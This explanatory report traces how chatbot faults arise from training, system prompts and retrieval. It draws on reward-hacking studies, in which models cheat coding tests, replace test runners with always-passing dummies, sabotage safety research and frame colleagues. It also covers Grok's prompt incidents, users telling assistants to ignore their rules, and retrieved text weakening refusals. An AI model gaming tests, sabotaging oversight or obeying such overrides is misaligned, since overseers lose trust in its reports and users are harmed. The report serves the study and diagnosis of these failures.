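The second experiment, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about tricks for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, and IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that its scores rose sharply on all the misalignment tests at the same point in training. The new behaviors included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues, according to a list quoted by CyberScoop.

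*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed. The model ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment rose as the cheating began. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

They also confirmed a strange remedy from the Anthropic study. When the system prompt used in training described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as a model that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with or without that prompt, so the model's behavior elsewhere seems to depend on whether it learns cheating as a permitted move in an exercise or as wrongdoing.

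Training first on documents that contained the same message didn't reduce misalignment. The model's statements about reward hacking became more favorable, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models trained without the documents. A model's statements about a behavior are therefore weak evidence of how the effects of training on that behavior will generalize.

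Other teams have found less misalignment, or none. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reproduced the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, those models cheated consistently but showed misalignment inconsistently, at rates of about 4% to 12% in the strongest cases.

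Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without telling them about any tricks. Both learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both do become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their varied tasks taught a set of tricks rather than a general character, but they concede that their training may have been too weak. Together, the studies show that a flawed reward reliably teaches the exploit itself, but nobody has fully worked out what determines whether it also changes behavior elsewhere.

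Flawed rewards are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), the technical report on a system trained with reinforcement learning, lists 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. One public collection returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. The developers checked the tasks before training, but they describe the training run as the real test because increasingly capable models then began to search for ways to raise their scores.

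### How a trained-in habit looks from outside

A post-training fault typically appears suddenly when a new model is released, and it also shows up through the API with no system prompt. Testing through the API this way removes the product's standing instructions and most of its wrapper, which helps rule these out as the cause. The sudden change is evidence against pretraining, because several releases often share one pretrained base, and a fault in the base should have shown up in earlier releases. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the dataset-swap experiments showed that instruction training can bring out a bias whose direction comes from the base.

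The cleanest check is to send the same prompts to two dated versions of a model, with no system prompt, and compare how often the habit appears. The prompts need to leave room for the habit, since a request for a one-word answer won't reveal frequent goblin metaphors. It also helps to know which model the product runs. Willison notes that ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o, so someone testing a different version through the API could have found no flattery and wrongly blamed the system prompt.

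Testing a model without a system prompt can also miss a fault in the weights. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With no system prompt, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good behavior after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect.

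When one of these models misbehaves in a product, the fault is in the weights, and the system prompt only triggers it. A request for a Python string is a reasonable instruction that a sound model would follow without harm. But an investigator would probably blame the prompt, because the misbehavior vanishes when it is removed. So it's worth testing with several harmless system prompts that resemble the product's own, as well as with none.

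Even a clear signature doesn't reveal which reward or data caused the habit. Rearranging the earlier formula shows why:

β·r(y) = log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) + log Z

Someone with both the old and the new model could estimate how strongly training had pushed each answer up or down relative to the others. But the estimate would reflect only the total reward, r, and many combinations of rewards give the same total. Supervised fine-tuning on examples with the same habit could also produce the same probabilities. For most commercial products, outsiders don't have the old model's probabilities.

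OpenAI used internal records to identify the Nerdy reward. It examined scored outputs from training, tracked the habit as training went on and searched the fine-tuning data. A user who first noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 could have shown that they came with the model, but could not have traced them from the product alone to a reward for a personality that GPT-5.5 never offered.

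## The system prompt

ChatGPT's Nerdy instructions brought out a habit that training had already put in the weights. A system prompt can also cause a failure that the same model wouldn't produce without it.

### How standing instructions enter the context

A model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, so the wrapper uses a template to put markers around each message and label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The system message usually comes first and stays in the context for every answer in the conversation.

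More than one company may contribute to the system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the model's developer writes the first instructions, the business building a product on the model adds its own, and the user's messages rank last. Each party sees only its own contribution. The headphone shop's staff would know what they had told the assistant about returns, but not what the model's developer had told it first. Willison found in August 2025 that OpenAI's API gave GPT-5 the current date even when a request included no system prompt.

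Some of this text gives the model facts that its weights lack. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls. Claude Opus 5's training data ended before then, so its system prompt includes a short account of the suspension.

The markers alone don't make a model obey the system message. A customer could tell the shop's assistant to ignore its rules and pay a refund, and a model that treated all text alike might comply. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes the usual remedy, an "instruction hierarchy" that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. Some developers teach the ranking through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow it. The drawback is that a model trained this way will prioritize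 the system prompt even when the prompt is bad.

### How one line affects other topics

The writer of an instruction usually has particular conversations in mind, but the model receives it in every conversation and has to work out where it applies. The essay *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* gives a harmless example. Its author wrote a 300-word description of a fictional woman, mentioned that she was half French, and told a model to answer as she would. The model answered the first message by talking about wine and cheese, which had nothing to do with the question.

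Goedecke, a software engineer, explains this by saying that training leaves a model with a range of possible personalities and the system prompt narrows them to one. The traits of a personality come together, so a line in the prompt that asks for one trait may bring others. This fits Marks and colleagues' argument that an assistant is a character learned from text. It would also explain why an instruction's side effects are hard to predict from its wording.

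### May 2025: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies to users who type "@grok" in a post. On May 14, 2025, the account began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast got such an answer when it asked for the statistics of the shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how a user asked Grok to confirm the salary of another player, Max Scherzer, and Grok replied by discussing murder rates among farmers and an anti-apartheid song. SpaceDaily reported that when another user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa.

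The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. Late the next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI's statement didn't quote the instruction or name the person who added it. The company normally reviews changes to the prompt, but it said this review "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks and posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

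A prompt edit explains the pattern well. Retrieved text is an unlikely source because the subject was the same whatever people asked, and a search for a player's salary should return pages about baseball. A fault in the weights would not normally appear before dawn and vanish by the afternoon with no new model. Grok's reply to one user said that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. That agrees with the company's account but is weak evidence on its own, since a model asked why it keeps raising a subject can produce a plausible reason whether or not the instruction exists.

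Users had found a similar problem in February, when they could read an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In May, outsiders had only the bot's replies and, later, the company's description of the edit.

### July 2025: sixteen hours of deprecated instructions

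On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". One thread began when a troll account described children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". According to PolitiFact, Grok responded with a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

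People first suspected a line in the system prompt that xAI had published. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had told Grok over the preceding weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them, and had removed the line on the day of the scandal. Willison's best guess was also that this line was the cause.

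xAI's own explanation, published late that Friday, was different. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated some code that runs before the bot receives a post. The update had the unintended effect of adding a set of old, deprecated instructions to the prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8.

The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, which lists eleven added instructions. Most seem harmless, such as the instructions to reply in the language of the post and to admit to guesses. To find the ones responsible, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes, so this was a replacement test on individual lines. The company blamed three instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also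 quotes. One was that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to work out the tone of a post and match it in the reply. The last was to give an engaging answer that sounded human and didn't repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI, the added instructions made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its "core values" and continue any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted them, then simulated the threads that had led to the worst replies and confirmed the problem was gone.

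That is a good test, but xAI published no rates and didn't say whether one line was enough to cause the behavior or whether it took all three. Testing all eight combinations of the lines on the same threads would have answered this. The explanation that Grok mirrored its users also doesn't account for every reply. Observers noticed antisemitic replies in threads with no clear prompting from users, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. The line about giving offense might explain those replies, but xAI didn't separate its effect from that of the line about tone.

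By this report's definition, the failure originated in the wrapper, because the code update assembled the wrong prompt. The harm came from the three lines the update added, and users would have seen the same replies if an employee had typed those lines in by hand.

### Was the model uninvolved?

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If this means that nobody had changed the weights, the evidence supports it. The behavior began soon after a code update, ended when the company removed the text, and affected no other service that used a Grok model.

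It is much less convincing as a claim that the model had no part in what happened. xAI's tests varied the lines but not the model, so they show how the lines affected Grok but not how they would have affected another model. None of the three lines is an instruction to be antisemitic. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that adjusting a system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that Grok's safety training must therefore have been looser. Bicking didn't offer an experiment either. Giving several companies' models the same threads and the same three lines, then counting the hateful replies, would settle the question, but no one appears to have published such a test.

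The closest thing to a controlled test of the system prompt is a *New York Times* analysis of Grok's politics. Reporters sent Grok the same 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through its API with system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

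By July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had publicly promised to make Grok less "woke", so the shifts to the left were presumably unintended. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So the prompts changed Grok's politics, though the people who wrote them didn't fully control how. The analysis wasn't about antisemitism, and it doesn't show how other models would have responded.

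Repeating the incident with the original model may now be impossible. The bot ran on Grok 3 at the time, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that nobody can query Grok 3 any longer.

On balance, the added lines introduced the fault and Grok's post-training failed to stop it. Matching the tone of a post is a reasonable instruction for a social media bot, and a well-trained model should follow it except in extremist threads. Dubiński and colleagues found something comparable in their tests, where a harmless request for a certain format brought out misbehavior that came from the weights. But nobody has shown that Grok 3 had a specific fault of that kind, and other companies' models also adopt hostile views, though milder ones, when given a system prompt that encourages this.

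### Experiments on prompt placement

The evidence for that comes from Neumann and colleagues, who tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model it was talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups, and asked it to write 200 words about every group. They put the information about the user in either the system prompt or the user's message. In some runs they gave only a hint about tastes and values, and in a control condition they left the information out.

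A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the lowest score across all the audiences from the highest, then averaged these gaps. A large gap means that the model's description of centrists, for example, depends heavily on who is asking. When the prompts named the user's group directly, putting this information in the system prompt instead of the user's message made the average gap 0.335 larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 larger for GPT-4o, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user's message gave the same information.

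Naming the user's group in the system prompt instead of the user's message also changed decisions. In one of 40 scenarios about allocating resources, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the same four candidates for an organ transplant A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. It also switched to a caricature of Black American speech. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so their rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Across the scenarios, for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control than naming it in the user's message did.

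Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to placement, but their two versions also differ in wording. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt named the group and then instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could easily produce a socialist's view of centrists even in a user's message. The study is good evidence that one general line in a system prompt can slant answers on many subjects, but it only weakly supports the claim that the line has more effect there than in a user's message.

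Two studies from October 2026 keep the wording fixed. In one, *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B 300 multiple-choice questions that it reliably answered correctly, along with a note recommending a wrong answer. The model got 10.9% of the questions wrong when the note was at the end of the system message, and 21.7% wrong when it came after the answer options, just before the model replied. When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed. The error rate was 67.2% with the note before the question and 40.4% with it after the options.

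The end of the system message is next to the start of the user's message in the context, so moving the note from one to the other changed its label but hardly changed its position. The error rate changed by only a few points. For this model, position mattered much more than label. Ni tested only one model, and the note was an opinion about a quiz question, so the result may not hold for other models or for standing rules.

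Laddha and colleagues tested rules directly on 14 open models, collecting almost 1.9 million replies. They gave each model conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalize the same field name, and recorded which one it followed. The operator's rule came first, in the system message (called a developer message in gpt-oss), and the conflicting instruction came later from the user, a tool or a saved note.

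| Model family | How often the operator's rule won |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

The percentages in the table leave out replies that followed neither instruction. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the hierarchy, which probably explains part of the difference, although the families also differ in other ways. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's rule less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The templates also put tool descriptions in the system message, and having them beside the rule may have made it less effective. Users would rarely have noticed, because at most 3% of the replies mentioned a conflict.

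Whether a long list of rules works better in the system prompt or the user's message can depend on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 160 rules for an essay and moved the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and didn't clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5.

The same prompt has different effects on different models. An investigator who tests a suspicious instruction from the system prompt by pasting it into a user message, or by trying it on a related model, may see no effect and wrongly rule it out as the cause.

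### The signature of a prompt fault

A prompt fault tends to start and stop abruptly, without a model release. Both Grok incidents began within hours of a change to the system prompt and ended within a day. When behavior changes along with a model release, the timing is much weaker evidence of the cause. In *Auditing Political Alignment*, Grok 3 took a position on abortion in 8% or fewer of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users, and the cause of the difference can't be determined from the audit.

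The fault also tends to stay in one product. In July the bot on X misbehaved while xAI's other services didn't, and the political slant the *Times* measured was largely absent from the business version. An investigator can check for this by sending the same questions to the product and to the bare API, though the comparison is imperfect because the API may add hidden text, as GPT-5's did. A fault in the wrapper or the output filter can also be limited to one product and appear overnight. So could the effects of a length instruction like the one Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code.

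Wording that echoes an instruction is more specific evidence. If an answer about a baseball salary turns to South African politics, that suggests something in the context told the model to raise the subject. In July, the talk of political incorrectness led people to correctly suspect the system prompt, but apparently to blame the wrong line. They picked a published line that seemed to match, while xAI, after running tests, blamed a similar one that nobody outside the company could see. A week later, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so the company evidently didn't regard the published line as the cause.

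Some instructions leave no echo because they tell the model to avoid something, like the ban on goblins in Codex.

### What published prompts prove

A published system prompt shows what the company told its model to do, at least in the version it chose to release. If an odd behavior starts on the day a matching line appears, that line is a likely cause, and anyone can test this by running the model with and without the line. Published prompts also make controlled experiments possible. For example, *Don't Change My View* (2025) gave Grok 4's prompt a conservative Christian slant and found that the change was detectable from the model's answers.

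A published system prompt doesn't prove that the model received that text and nothing else. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for almost two months when the deprecated instructions took effect, but Willison found that the blamed line about political correctness had never appeared in the published history. The company updated that history by hand. Even an automatic copy of the prompt file could have missed the lines, because other code added them afterwards. Only a record of the complete context sent to the model would have shown them.

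Anthropic keeps a dated archive of the prompts for its Claude apps that goes back to 2024. In April 2026 Willison described it as the only major AI company to publish the prompts for its chat products, although xAI had put Grok's on GitHub the year before. For current models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on, so an investigator who sees odd behavior only in those chats can't rule out the prompt by reading the archive. Tool descriptions also take up context, and Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* lists 23 tools in Claude's chat app.

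Hidden prompts sometimes leak. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its personas, including one meant to persuade users of conspiracy theories. Text taken directly from a company's site is fairly good evidence of what the company wrote. It is more reliable than a chatbot's answer to a question about its instructions, which may leave lines out or make them up.

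## Retrieved text and tool outputs

A system prompt usually stays the same across conversations, but retrieved text and tool outputs can differ for every question, and much of this text comes from outside the vendor.

### Where a search can go wrong

When the headphone shop's assistant looks up the return policy, the search has five steps, and each can introduce its own fault.

1. The model writes a *query*. If it leaves out the shop's name, the results may describe other shops' policies.
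2. The search engine *searches* its index of pages. The shop's new policy page may not be in the index yet.
3. The engine *ranks* the matches, and the product keeps only the top few. An old copy of the page may rank above the current one.
4. Software cuts an *excerpt* from each page. The excerpt may include "30 days" but lose the next sentence, which limits that period to older orders.
5. The wrapper *inserts* the excerpts into the context. If it drops their dates, the model can't tell the old page from the new one.

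Ranking becomes less reliable when pages copy one another. *EchoSpec* (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and gave a search agent the top three passages for each query. It reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning follow the repeated claim. Three copies can fill all three places, and an agent that treats them as independent sources will conclude that the evidence agrees.

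Chatbots seem to have more trouble finding the right page than reading it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote Hindi fluently, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. The BBC is easy to find online, so retrieval probably fails more often with less prominent sources.

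### Bad sources, misread sources and guesses

A model with search can repeat a bad source, misread a good one, or guess when the search finds nothing useful. Each fault needs a different fix, but the answers can sound equally confident in all three cases.

Meta AI seems to have repeated a bad source in a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

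If the shop's page correctly gave 14 days for headphones and 30 for speakers, but the assistant told a customer asking about headphones 30 days, the fault would instead lie in the model's reading of the page.

Models' guesses are harder to spot because they are often right. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% to 97% with search on. Each question had five options, so random guessing would have scored 20%. Errors can also come from the question. When the researchers added subtle false premises to the questions, the most vulnerable chatbot accepted them and made up a matching answer 64% of the time.

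Chatbots also decline to answer less often than they used to. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, a period in which they adopted live search. The share of non-answers to its questions about false news claims fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Fewer non-answers explain only part of the increase, because the false share also rose among the questions they answered, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the increase to live search, but the models changed in other ways that year too.

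### Where a tool call can go wrong

In a tool call, the model sends a request, a program carries it out and returns text, and the model reads that text. For example, the shop's assistant might look up when the customer bought her headphones.

| Step | Possible fault | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The model picks the wrong tool or enters the wrong details | It looks up another customer's order |
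| Execution | The program fails or uses old data | The order database times out |
| Returned text | The output is incomplete or ambiguous | The date comes back as 03/04, which could mean March or April |
| Reading | The model misinterprets correct output | It counts from the delivery date instead of the purchase date |

Reading a file or running a command can fail in the same ways. For example, a program may return only the start of a long file, and the model may answer as if it had all of it.

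An error message is often the least harmful failure, because the model can try again or tell the user. Empty output is riskier. If the database returns no orders, the customer may never have bought anything, the model may have entered the wrong customer number, or the database may have failed. A well-designed tool returns a different message in each case. The fault lies in the tool's output if it doesn't, and in the model's reading if the model ignores a clear message. Rerunning the same model with the correct output helps show which is at fault.

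To a user, a missing tool result can look the same as conversation history lost by the wrapper, because in both cases the model lacks a fact it needs.

### Grok 4 looks itself up

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts on X. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently answered "Hitler", as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports. xAI explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had already removed the instructions behind the earlier posts, but the meme was still on the web for the new model to find.

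Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to the visible log, Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and then searched X for his posts about the conflict. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked a question about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes the same behavior when reporters asked about colonizing Mars.

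The behavior varied between runs. For another user, Grok looked for its own earlier posts on the conflict, found none, searched the web for its reported stance and answered "Palestine". The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

The system prompt that Grok repeated to Willison didn't mention Musk. It instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide to its own. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when someone asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, then looked up statements by Musk or xAI to align itself with the company.

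The search results were part of the problem in the surname case but not in the Musk case. In the surname case, the results supplied the word "Hitler", and without the meme in them Grok would probably have answered something else. But the model also searched for a name it didn't have, then treated a joke as the answer. In the Musk case, the search correctly returned his posts. Posts with the opposite view might have changed Grok's answer, but the model would still have been deferring to Musk, a fault that began with the query. The logged query is also better evidence than the model's stated reasoning, because it records what the model did.

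Grok had no known instruction to search for Musk, so the habit probably came from the weights, but xAI changed the system prompt first. Willison reports that xAI added one line instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and another instructing it to avoid searching the web or X when asked about its identity. These lines work around the habit without removing it. xAI seems to have agreed, since *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the company promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment in the prompt.

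### Did Pravda reach chatbots through training or search?

Grok's log showed where its material came from. Most products reveal less, and researchers have disagreed about how Russian propaganda gets into chatbots' answers. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that the network's intended audience was language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

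Pravda's articles could reach a chatbot through training data or live search. A vendor can quickly block a website from its search results, but removing what a model has learned can require expensive retraining.

NewsGuard reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, and argued that Pravda appears when chatbots are asked about a "data void", a topic that reliable sources barely cover.

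| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each asked four times in each of two countries |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found fairly similar rates of linking to Pravda but differed on how often chatbots endorsed the claims. NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation, some with instructions for getting around safeguards. It also counted answers as false if they repeated the claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, and three of their 13 questions concerned broad claims that mainstream outlets had already debunked. Neither study measured how often ordinary users get answers that endorse false claims.

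NewsGuard's report treats retrieved data and training data as the same, but its evidence is mostly about search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, weeks before the report came out and almost certainly too late for the model's training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) also reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held only 37 of the Pravda network's articles in November 2024. Developers also collect web pages themselves, so the low count doesn't rule out training as a route.

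Alyukov and colleagues found that Pravda links appeared only in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and never in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. If training on Pravda had changed the models' general picture of the war, answers to the broad questions should have shown some effect. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim.

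This is good evidence that the links came from gaps in search results, but it explains the false answers less well. Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers, yet it never linked to Pravda. Those answers could have come from other web pages, from Gemini's weights, or from Gemini accepting what the question implied. Alyukov and colleagues didn't turn search off, so they can't separate these causes, and they concede that they can't fully rule out made-up answers.

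Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates articles in bulk whether or not other outlets cover the topic, so it doesn't seem to be targeting gaps. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps even if it doesn't target them. In either case, the false claim enters the product through retrieval.

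Later results also suggest that sources matter. In the July 2026 test, six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared in Claude's answers more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The harder questions may have had worse sources available, which would fit the data-void explanation.

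Training data could matter more in future models. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages. To find out whether a model had memorized propaganda, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model with no search, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. But a model doesn't necessarily learn every page in the archive. Llama couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

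DFRLab couldn't test Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab's prediction that the archived pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes further than this evidence supports. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence may not endorse the article's claims to a user. Some developers already take precautions. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda's domains from the pretraining data.

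Blocking domains from search is also only a partial remedy. In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives. Many of those pages were on mainstream sites.

Researchers could test the grooming claim better by asking each question with search on and off, and by adding questions about invented claims that nobody has published. False answers that appear only with search on would point to retrieval, while those that persist with it off would suggest a cause in the weights. If a chatbot affirmed the invented claims as often as the published ones, it would probably be accepting whatever the question implied.

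### Harmless documents can weaken refusals

Retrieved text can also change a model's behavior even when nothing in the text is false or dangerous. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used a separate model to judge whether each answer was safe. With the paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

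Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, too few to explain the increase. The unsafe rate rose for most models even when all five paragraphs were safe.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

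Gemma's improvement is misleading. It was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions too.

Models sometimes used safe information in harmful ways. For example, one model given a passage about police tracking vehicles produced advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous knowledge of their own, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked without documents, and that this doesn't fully carry over to summarizing sources.

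Their comparison changed the instructions as well as the documents, so it can't show that the documents alone caused the effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes more carefully. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Unsafe answers were most common when the documents contained the answer and least common with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the problem.

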